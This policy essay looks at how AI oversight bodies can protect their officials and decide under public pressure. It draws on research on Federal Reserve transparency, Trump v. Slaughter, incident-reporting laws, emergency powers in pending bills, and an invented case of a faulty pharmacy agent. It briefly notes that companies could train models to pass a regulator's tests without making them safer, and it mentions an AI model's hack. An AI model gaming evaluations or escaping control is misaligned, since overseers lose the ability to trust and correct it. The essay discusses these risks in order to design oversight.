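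No comparable evidence supports guards and home security. Quick had a security detail and still resigned, while Jeff Duchin in Seattle stayed and credited the sheriff's support. The institution should pay for security so that officials without savings can afford to hold the post. It should keep paying after they leave, because abuse can worsen then, as it did for Yoel Roth a month after he left Twitter. But guards and screening can also discourage ordinary critics from coming to meetings.

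### Shared responsibility

A body can also make its members less attractive targets by issuing decisions in its own name. Meta's Oversight Board assigns each case to five unnamed members and publishes the ruling as the board's own once a majority of all members approve it. The European Central Bank does not publish how each member of its governing council votes, partly because the national central bank heads on the council could face pressure at home.

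An old objection to this is Alexander Hamilton's warning that dividing executive power "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". Chief Justice Roberts quoted it in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court's ruling on the president's power to dismiss regulators. Similarly, the psychologists Steven Karau and Kipling Williams combined 78 studies in 1993 and found that people generally put less effort into a shared task than into their own, especially when nobody could identify their contribution.

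Whether the public should know who took part in a decision depends on what each person did. Anyone with a vote holds public power and may have a conflict of interest, as Collin Burns did at the US center that tests AI models, so a body should publish its members' names and financial interests. An engineer who examined a system's logs has no vote, and others can check her report without knowing her name, though a court or inspector should still be able to identify her. For individual votes, a body could publish the count and any dissenting reasons immediately, then add the names after the pressure campaign has passed.

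Crisis manuals commonly recommend using a single trained spokesperson. If that person says on Monday only what the health authority knows and when it will decide, the director also has no earlier statement to defend on Friday. The spokesperson may become the new target, though, so they should get the same security, and the job should probably rotate.

### Revealing results and revealing actions

Shielding officials from blame could also shield them from the consequences of poor work. Economists have studied which information about an official improves her work. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat (2005) distinguishes information about the consequences of an expert's action from information about the action itself. An expert who knows that others will see her choice has a reason to ignore her own evidence and choose what they would expect an able person to choose. Her decision is then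 more likely to be wrong, and observers learn less about her ability.

Suppose half of officials are experts who always know whether to withdraw a product, and the other half rely on a test that is right 80% of the time. Everyone knows that withdrawal is right in 70% of cases. Experts therefore recommend withdrawal 70% of the time, and the others do so 62% of the time if they follow their test (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). An observer who sees only an official's recommendation will think there is a 53% chance that she is an expert if she recommends withdrawal, and a 44% chance if she recommends keeping the product. Recommending the unusual option makes her look less able, even when her test favours it.

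Officials who care only about their reputation will hide about one in five of the test results that favour keeping the product, just enough to recommend withdrawal as often as the experts do. If observers also learn which choice was right, hiding results no longer helps their reputation. An official who turns out to be right looks more able whichever option she chose, and one who turns out to be wrong cannot be an expert.

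Revealing how a decision turned out can do harm when one possible mistake is much worse than the other. In *Costly transparency*, Fox and Van Weelden show that an expert who expects others to learn the consequences may become more likely to choose the option that is probably right, which can leave the public worse off. Suppose an AI system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. An official who leaves it running will look right nine times out of ten, even if the disaster would be bad enough to justify switching it off. Reviewers should therefore ask what risk the official estimated and how they weighed it, as well as whether the disaster happened.

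### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The best evidence on publishing deliberations comes from an accident at the US Federal Reserve, the country's central bank. Staff had taped meetings of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates, since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were later erased. In October 1993, while a congressman was pressing the Fed to be more open, most members learned that typed transcripts had survived. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and members expected transcripts of future meetings to be published in the same way.

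Alan Greenspan, the Fed chairman, had told Congress that publishing meeting transcripts would stop members from trying out half-formed ideas. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, tested this with meetings from 1989 to 1997. Greenspan opened the policy discussion by proposing an interest rate, and the researchers recorded whether each member disagreed aloud. Members were less likely to disagree aloud after 1993, even accounting for economic conditions. Their formal votes, which the Fed had always published, did not change. Meade and Stasavage explain that one would expect this if the transcripts were the cause, since publication made only the discussion newly visible.

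Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, looked for both benefits and harm. They used software to count words and identify topics in meetings from the four years before and the four years after the change, and separated two parts of each meeting. In the first part, members present views of the economy that they have prepared over several weeks. In the second, they respond to the chairman's proposal.

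| Average change per member after 1993 | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 10% more | 30% more |
| Numbers cited | 53% more | 45% more |
| Separate contributions | No clear change | 16% fewer |
| Questions | No clear change | 29% fewer |

Members were speaking at greater length, with more data and less back-and-forth. But other things also changed in the 1990s, and the Fed began lightly editing its transcripts, which could have removed short interruptions. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newcomers with veterans at the same meetings. Newcomers have more of a reputation to build, so publication should affect them more.

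Newcomers did prepare more. Compared with colleagues who had 20 more years at the Fed, they increased how many numbers they cited in the economic discussion by about half the earlier average, and they raised a wider range of topics. But in the policy discussion they cut their questions by about half the earlier average, kept to fewer topics and became less likely to oppose Greenspan. When the researchers repeated the test as if the change had happened in October 1990, they found almost none of these differences.

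Hansen and colleagues compared the two effects by measuring how often other members took up a speaker's topics. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, particularly with Greenspan, which suggests that better preparation mattered at least as much as conformity. But a well-prepared newcomer could persuade the chairman of something false, so greater influence doesn't prove that newcomers were right.

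A newer paper, *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026), estimates how often members were right, using data from 1970 to 2008 and a mathematical model of their knowledge, preferences and concern for reputation. In its estimates, publishing the discussions led to better recommendations in recessions and worse ones in booms. The overall effect was positive if errors in either direction are considered equally bad, mainly because members suppressed their own biases to look competent and impartial. These results depend on the model's assumptions, including how it infers which policy was correct.

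Calomiris (2020) argues that members also settle potentially embarrassing differences before the meeting. The Fed's Washington-based governors cast 204 dissenting votes between 1957 and 1993. Over the next 20 years they cast four, while the presidents of the Fed's regional banks cast 72. The governors work in the same buildings as the chairman, so they can easily talk to him beforehand. But the long decline in their dissent may have other causes, and Meade and Stasavage found no effect of the transcripts on votes up to 1997.

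All of these studies compare apparent secrecy with publication after five years. They are good evidence against keeping the record secret forever. They don't test live broadcasts to people who are threatening a committee's members, but the fall in questions and open disagreement suggests that such broadcasts would make the committee even more cautious.

### Private discussion, published reasons

The Fed now keeps its deliberations private while they are under way and publishes records of them later. Its policy limits what committee members and staff may say in public from the second Saturday before a meeting until the end of the day after it. The last of these quiet periods in 2026 runs from 28 November to 10 December, according to the Atlanta Fed's *Blackout Periods*. The Fed says the rule is meant to make deliberation more effective and communication clearer. The committee publishes its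 decision and the votes on the last day of the meeting. Minutes that summarise the arguments without naming speakers normally follow three weeks later, and transcripts after about five years.

This schedule may change. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Fed, promised a review before the end of 2026 that covers minutes, transcripts and press conferences, according to the asset manager State Street. He studied the same problem for the Bank of England in 2014, and his report sought to balance public demand for openness with genuine deliberation, according to Schonhardt-Bailey. He recommended promptly publishing the decision, a summary of the reasons and each member's vote, according to the World Economic Forum's *How can we improve central bank transparency?* (2015). The Bank now waits eight years to publish transcripts of the sessions where members state their positions, and it keeps the earlier exploratory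 discussions private.

An AI oversight body could copy this separation, with shorter delays. Members need to meet in private so that they can ask basic questions and change their minds. As soon as a decision takes effect, the body should publish it, along with the evidence for it and the options it rejected. The body should also keep a full record of its discussions, because published reasons can be a simplified account written afterwards. It should release that record while people can still learn from it, so a five-year delay would be too long for software that will be obsolete in two years.

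A quiet period also needs care in an emergency, because silence lets rumours spread, as OpenAI's board found. Members can keep their opinions to themselves while staff continue to publish facts.

### Removal of regulators after *Trump v. Slaughter*

None of these measures protects an official from the person who can dismiss her. The usual remedy is a fixed term during which she can be removed only for misconduct or neglect. Virginia's appointed judges showed no significant change in sentencing before elections, which is some evidence that secure officials pander less. In 1993, Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 developed countries and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no worse growth. But countries whose voters especially dislike inflation may also choose independent central banks, so independence may not be the only cause of the lower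 inflation.

The United States has now largely ruled out this protection for federal regulators. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The law allowed him to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". He alleged none of these and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the restriction was unconstitutional. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that courts had at first applied broadly to protect multi-member boards, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* explains.

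The Supreme Court majority reasoned that the FTC uses executive powers when it writes binding rules, investigates and penalises companies, and takes them to court. The Constitution gives those powers to the president, so in the majority's view he must be able to remove the people who use them. An AI regulator that could fine a company or block a release would almost certainly fall under the same rule. The Court left more room for protecting members of other kinds of body from removal.

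| Type of AI body | Could the law protect its members from dismissal at will? |
|---|---|
| Federal agency that makes rules, fines companies or blocks releases | Almost certainly not |
| Federal body that only investigates and informs Congress | Probably, though the Court did not define the limits |
| Specialised federal court that hears appeals | Undecided |
| State regulator | Depends on the state's own constitution |
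| Oversight board inside a company | Yes, through its charter or contracts |

Congress could therefore have a protected body investigate AI incidents and publish its findings, and leave an agency under the president to decide what to do. The president could still ignore the findings, but he would have to do so in public. Congress can also require the agency to publish its evidence before an order takes effect, and can give its members fixed terms, although the president could end them early.

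The Court made a serious argument that accountability suffers when regulators answer to nobody the voters can remove, because voters then don't know whom to blame for a bad decision. The majority added that agencies independent of the president often become more subservient to Congress. But a presidential election covers hundreds of issues, and few voters will choose a president based on a decision about one AI model. And if the president can dismiss a regulator within days, a phone call from the White House will influence that regulator more than a large number of angry messages.

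On the same day, the Court voted five to four to protect Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve. Bomboy's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (2026) says the administration had not let her argue her case before Trump dismissed her. Roberts wrote that "ruinous financial panics" followed the last time the country gave up an independent bank, according to NPR's *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government’s regulatory structure* (2026). The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that the Fed's exception rests on a historical tradition of independent monetary policy. AI regulation has no such tradition, so Congress can give an AI regulator the Fed's rules for meetings but probably not its governors' job security.

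European law protects some regulators much more strongly. Under the EU's data protection regulation, members of national data protection authorities serve for at least four years, take no instructions and can be dismissed only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions of the job. Each authority must also have its own public budget. In 2014, the EU's highest court enforced an earlier EU rule on regulators' independence against Hungary, which had ended its data protection supervisor's term early when it replaced his office in 2012. But the ruling came more than two years after he lost the post.

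The EU has not given all its AI regulators the same protection. The AI Act requires national authorities to act independently and impartially, but it has no equivalent rule on dismissal. The AI Office, which supervises the makers of general-purpose models, is part of the European Commission.

Separate funding protects an institution rather than a person. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve instead of relying on an annual vote in Congress, and the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024. The next year, Congress nearly halved the maximum the bureau could draw. Industry fees are another option, but they bring their own pressure. The FDA's fees came with review deadlines that may have led to hurried approvals.

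### Whether protected officials become captured

Officials who hear less from the public may hear mostly from the companies they regulate, which can afford to send experts to every meeting. The officials may then see problems as those companies do, which economists call regulatory capture. Closed deliberation can also exclude critics who are right. Ofqual, for example, would have learned less about its grading model if students had been unable to complain in public.

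Ireland's data protection authority has strong legal independence and supervises many of the largest American technology companies, but critics have long accused it of being too lenient. In one case, it proposed fining WhatsApp €30 million to €50 million. Regulators from other European countries objected, their joint board required it to reconsider, and the final fine in 2021 was €225 million. The low proposal doesn't prove that industry had captured the authority, since regulators can honestly disagree about a penalty. But the authority's independence from the Irish government did not settle whether the fine was high enough. Review by outsiders with different interests changed the result, and such review is a possible remedy for capture.

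Protection should therefore shield officials from punishment while keeping their decisions open to correction. A body can disclose every meeting with a company, bar its members from working for companies they regulated until some years after they leave, and let an outside reviewer see the full record. Courts should be able to overturn its decisions. These checks take time and money, and they can't remove the industry's advantage in expertise. If a body depends on companies for its evidence and publishes neither its reasons nor its results, it should have less protection, because public anger might be the only remaining check on it.

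### Hearing the public accurately

A protected body still needs to know what people think, but the messages it receives are a poor measure of public opinion. Suppose 10% of residents want the health authority's software switched off, and 2% of them write to the director. The other 90% want to keep it, but only 0.02% of them write. More than nine in ten messages will then come from people who want the software switched off.

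A properly random sample of 1,000 people would give a result within about three percentage points of the true figure 19 times out of 20. Even a sample of 500 would come within about four and a half points as often. Real polls are less accurate because many people refuse to answer. A body that recruits a panel of willing residents in advance, and adjusts for the kinds of people missing from it, could get answers within a day or two.

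People may not have thought about the question before a pollster calls, and their answers may depend on how much they know about the case, as with opinions on criminal sentences. Citizens' panels deal with this by giving a random sample of people time to study the evidence, question experts and talk to each other. When Texas electricity companies used a version called deliberative polling in the late 1990s, the share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84% over a weekend of discussion.

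The organisers of a panel choose the experts and the briefing papers, and so can influence the result. Opponents should therefore help choose both. A panel also takes weeks to arrange, which is too slow for a decision due within days. Panels are better suited to questions of value that an oversight body can foresee, such as how much longer patients should wait in order to avoid one fatal software error. The director could then use the answer in every later emergency.

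She needs a separate channel for technical evidence, with staff who can check a report and reply to its sender, because she can't learn from a poll or a panel whether the software misread a patient's blood pressure. Aviation has had such a channel since 1976. NASA collects confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers and others, and removes their names before sharing what it learns. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports them promptly.

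With a similar channel, the health authority would ask doctors for the date, the hospital, the software's ranking and the ranking they thought was correct. Staff could then check each report against the logs and identify which doctors had seen an error themselves and which were repeating a colleague's story. Some reports would be mistaken, and a rival software company might send false ones. But three doctors with checkable cases would no longer compete with 9,000 other messages for the director's attention.

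## A timetable for deciding in an AI emergency

An oversight body with secure members and good channels for evidence can still decide badly if it has to work out its procedure during a pressure campaign. It needs to know in advance when a company must report an incident, what it can order the company to do and how long an order lasts. Several laws and bills now set such rules for AI, mostly with time limits of days or weeks, but a rapid pressure campaign can peak within hours.

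### How soon companies must report

The table gives the main deadlines for companies that develop AI. The last row shows a pending US bill as it stood in July (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Trahan has since revised the bill.

| Rule | Deadline for the company's report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most other serious incidents | Postponed for most systems until December 2027 or later |
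| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | 72 hours, or 24 hours to the police if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Bill |

High-risk systems in the EU include software that screens job applicants or helps to run a power grid. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many tasks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary EU code that turns the requirement to report incidents with these models "without undue delay" into fixed deadlines. It allows two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of a model, ten for a death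 and fifteen for other serious harm. Illinois has also passed a law on incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws require actual harm, such as an injury, while an earlier draft of the federal bill did not. The theft of a model that has not yet hurt anyone might therefore never trigger the deadline in California. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists unauthorised access to a model and loss of control over it as incidents in themselves.

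All these deadlines are long compared with a campaign. On average, a leading hashtag in 2016 left the top 50 within 12 hours, and mentions of Australia's eSafety Commissioner peaked within about two days of her first court order. A Californian company that follows the ordinary rule could report nearly two weeks after such a peak. When a campaign is loudest, an oversight body will often have a video and thousands of messages but no official account from the company.

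Shorter deadlines would help only up to a point, because a company that has to report within six hours may not yet know what happened. A brief first notice followed by a fuller report would work better. The EU's cybersecurity rules already require this of essential services, which must send a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within about a month.

### What regulators could block

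The EU's AI Office has had the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A scientific panel of independent experts can send the office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The alert has to give facts and reasons, so it is a much better basis for action than a surge of messages. But an alert doesn't suspend anything by itself, and the AI Act sets no deadline for the office to respond.

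Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, notes in an analysis of the FRONTIER Act that no US federal law requires oversight of the most advanced AI models. Three bills would change this. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This might prevent some emergencies, but it would be less help to a regulator watching a video of a model that people already use.

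The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. It would also let the government limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. Its sponsors want emergency powers for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Hashim and colleagues report that those powers would take effect almost immediately after the bill passed, but most of its other measures would take 18 months.

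The July text of the FRONTIER Act has the most detailed emergency procedure. The Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order after a preliminary judgement that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and the order would take effect as soon as the company received it. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this step if the danger was too close to allow it. An order could cover a whole model or only certain customers or uses, and would have to state the conditions for lifting it.

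A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most, and the Secretary could not issue another on the same facts. The company could ask for a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to decide. To continue the restriction, the Secretary would have to put the evidence in writing and issue a final order, which would last 90 days. Each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at that time. A company could apply to have an order lifted and would get an answer within 14 days.

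This procedure is fast enough for a campaign that peaks within hours, but it has weaknesses. The Secretary would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones, so the public might wait weeks for the reasons. Until a final order followed, courts could hear only constitutional claims against a provisional one. The Secretary would decide alone, and the president can dismiss the Secretary. In its favour, the bill would bar everyone in the federal government, including the president, from using any other route to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, which would make it harder to stop a model with a phone call.

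The bill also does little to ensure that anyone is ready to advise the Secretary, and a power to act within hours is of limited use if nobody on duty can read a model's logs. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that an earlier draft authorised $100 million a year and special pay for technical experts, while the July bill does little more than define the post of the official in charge.

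Another bill, proposed by Representative Ted Lieu, would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security, which could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). House members unveiled the bill in July after a hack by an OpenAI model, according to Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026). If Congress gave both departments the power without saying which should act first, each might wait for the other.

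### Three tools to prepare in advance

Setting a threshold in advance lets people make the hardest judgement at a calmer time. American stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close. They halt it again at 13% and close for the day at 20%. These "circuit breakers" stopped trading four times in March 2020, without anyone having to decide during a panic whether the fall was bad enough to justify a halt.

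An AI regulator could decide in advance that a company must switch off a feature within 12 hours if independent testers reproduce a dangerous action in at least 3 of 100 attempts. The threshold should be based on verified events, because anyone who could organise a campaign could trigger a threshold based on complaints.

An interim measure is safer if it expires unless someone renews it, because it can then end without anyone first having to admit a mistake. In September 2008, during the financial crisis, the US Securities and Exchange Commission banned short selling, a way of betting that a share's price will fall, in about 800 financial companies. The law limited such emergency orders to 30 days, and the ban ended after less than three weeks. That December, the commission's chairman, Christopher Cox, said it would not do it again, because the costs seemed to outweigh the benefits.

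A busy regulator will tend to take the easiest option, which may mean leaving a ban in place. With an expiry date, the ban lapses by default, so officials who want to keep it have to produce evidence.

An order should also specify the conditions for lifting it early. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The next day the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded 171 aircraft with the same kind of panel until each had passed an inspection, so Boeing's critics and customers could both see what had to happen before the planes flew again. The FAA approved the inspection method 18 days later, and airlines began returning the planes to service.

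Independent written votes protect members from being swayed by each other's first reactions. In the 1980s researchers at the RAND Corporation and the University of California, Los Angeles, developed a method for deciding when operations such as a heart bypass are appropriate. Typically, nine experts privately rate each kind of case from 1 to 9. They then meet, see how far their ratings differ, discuss the reasons and privately rate the cases again.

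Before anyone speaks, each member of an AI oversight body would write down how likely the danger is, how much harm it would do and what would be lost in a suspension. The chair could then see whether members disagree about the facts or about how to weigh them. Written estimates stop the first confident speaker from setting everyone else's estimate, though members still won't be fully independent because they will all have seen the same video.

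### An invented case

The following case is invented. About 2,000 pharmacies use an AI agent to process repeat prescriptions. On Sunday night a video spreads that appears to show the agent approving ten times the correct dose of a blood thinner for a woman who is now in hospital. By morning 40,000 people have asked the regulator to shut the agent down. Another 25,000, many of them patients who rely on it, want the regulator to leave it alone.

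Let p be the probability that the agent has a dangerous fault, H the number of serious injuries the fault would cause each day, and C the number a suspension would cause each day by delaying prescriptions. The regulator should suspend the agent if p × H is greater than C.

About one in ten similar videos in the regulator's files turned out to show a real fault, so the regulator starts with p = 0.1. Its staff estimate that H is 50 and C is 4.

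| Time since the video | What the regulator does | Calculation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | Obtains the company's first account, orders it to keep its logs, and collects members' written estimates | 0.1 × 50 = 5, which is more than 4 | Suspend the agent for up to three days and publish the reasons |
| 24 hours | Confirms that the company can switch off high-risk drugs alone | 0.1 × 40 = 4, which is more than 1 | Narrow the suspension to those drugs |
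| 3 days | Receives independent test results, which lower p to 0.02 | 0.02 × 50 = 1, which is less than 4 | Lift the suspension |
| 14 days | Checks new reports and compares its estimates with what happened | Repeated with the new figures | Publish a review and set any lasting conditions |

The change at 24 hours is worthwhile because high-risk drugs account for 40 of the 50 possible injuries a day but only one of the four that a full suspension would cause. A full suspension prevents an average of five injuries a day and causes four, a net gain of one. The narrower suspension, which a regulator would miss if it considered only a full suspension or none, prevents an average of four and causes one, a net gain of three.

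On the third day, the testers finish running the agent on thousands of old prescriptions. Their test would reveal a real fault about 82% of the time, and it finds none. By Bayes' rule, this lowers p from 0.1 to about 0.02. Even the narrower suspension is no longer worthwhile, because 0.02 × 40 is 0.8, which is less than 1.

The first decision was close. The regulator should suspend the whole agent only if p is above 0.08 (4 ÷ 50), so it would have left the agent running if one video in fifteen had been real. Members should therefore record a range for each estimate as well as a single number. If they disagree mostly about p, testing is urgent. If they disagree mostly about C, someone should phone pharmacies to ask how long they would take to process prescriptions by hand.

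At p = 0.1, nine out of ten such suspensions will turn out to be unnecessary, and outcome bias will make them look reckless. That is another reason to publish the estimates on the first day.

The 40,000 messages on one side and the 25,000 on the other don't appear in the calculation. Outrage counts only as evidence about p or the harm. If three pharmacists in different towns send records of tenfold doses, p should rise sharply. A patient who explains that she would run out of heart medicine may show that C is too low. Fear can also cause measurable harm, for example if patients stop taking their pills. But the regulator should not count threatened violence as a harm that it could prevent by giving in, because that would make threats effective.

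The calculation also treats all serious injuries as equal, although the public may care more about those a machine causes. A citizens' panel should consider whether to give those injuries more weight before any emergency occurs. The calculation works best for harm that continues from day to day and that officials can estimate from past cases. A very small chance of a disaster that has never happened is much harder to estimate.

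Legal powers may not fit such a case either. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to argue that a one-in-ten chance of a prescription fault was an imminent catastrophic risk. Regulators need more limited powers for less serious dangers, or they will have to choose between an extreme order and no order.

### Where the timetable could fail

Thresholds can be badly chosen or become outdated. In January 2016 China introduced circuit breakers that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7% fall. This happened on two of the first four trading days, probably in part because investors rushed to sell before a halt, and regulators abandoned the breakers that week. American exchanges had set their limits in index points, and by October 1997 share prices had risen so much that a fall of only about 7% closed the market early. The exchanges switched to percentages the next year.

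King sees a similar weakness in the FRONTIER Act, which covers models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. The regulator could raise that threshold but not lower it, even though better methods may soon produce models just as dangerous as those covered with less computing. He recommends letting the regulator move it in either direction. Regular reviews would also help, as would letting a body depart from a threshold if it immediately publishes its reasons.

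Companies can also game the rules. The FRONTIER Act's 72 hours begin when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company could delay its report by investigating slowly. A company that knows the regulator's test could train its model to pass without making it safer. Inspectors can reduce both problems by checking internal messages after an incident and keeping some tests secret, but they will not catch every case.

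Competition may lead companies to loosen thresholds they set for themselves. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is understandable, since a company that holds back alone may lose customers without making anyone safer, but every company can make the same argument. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would let a large developer change its framework as long as it published a justification within 30 days, which would make loosening visible but not prevent it. The SAFE AI Act's government standards would be harder for one company to weaken, though the whole industry could still lobby against them.

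Temporary bans may become permanent, as Germany's three-month reactor shutdown did, and an expiry date does not fully prevent this. An American national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, but for more than four decades presidents have renewed the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979. The FRONTIER Act would allow any number of 90-day renewals. Requiring a new finding each time is a good start. A stronger rule would leave the decision on a second renewal to people who had no part in the original order and so have no earlier decision to defend.

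People can die because a decision is delayed or because a technology is suspended. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, FAA staff estimated that about 15 more would crash over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. The agency warned pilots and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In March 2019 a second crash, in Ethiopia, killed 157 people. Many countries grounded the aircraft within two days, but the FAA waited another day for evidence that linked the crashes. The public was right to demand a grounding, and waiting for firm proof had been dangerous.

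The timetable deals with part of this problem by requiring the regulator to make a first decision at six hours, on whatever evidence exists, and to count the injuries that a suspension would cause. A six-hour deadline could lead to rushed mistakes like those researchers suspect at the FDA. The regulator can reduce that risk by writing the instructions for pharmacies months ahead, so that staff only have to fill in the names of the system and the drugs.

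Staff also need to practise these steps, but rehearsals may not resemble a real crisis. In 2019 the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, a series of exercises simulating a flu pandemic that began in China. The exercises exposed shortages of medical supplies and confusion over which agency was in charge. Both problems recurred the next year with COVID-19. Finding a weakness in a rehearsal is therefore useful only if someone has the money and authority to fix it.

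An exercise also can't make people fear for their families, but it can start without warning on a Sunday night, flood the inbox with thousands of invented messages and hide three genuine fault reports among them. The organisers can then measure how long staff take to find the reports, reach the company's engineers and issue an order that a pharmacist can follow.
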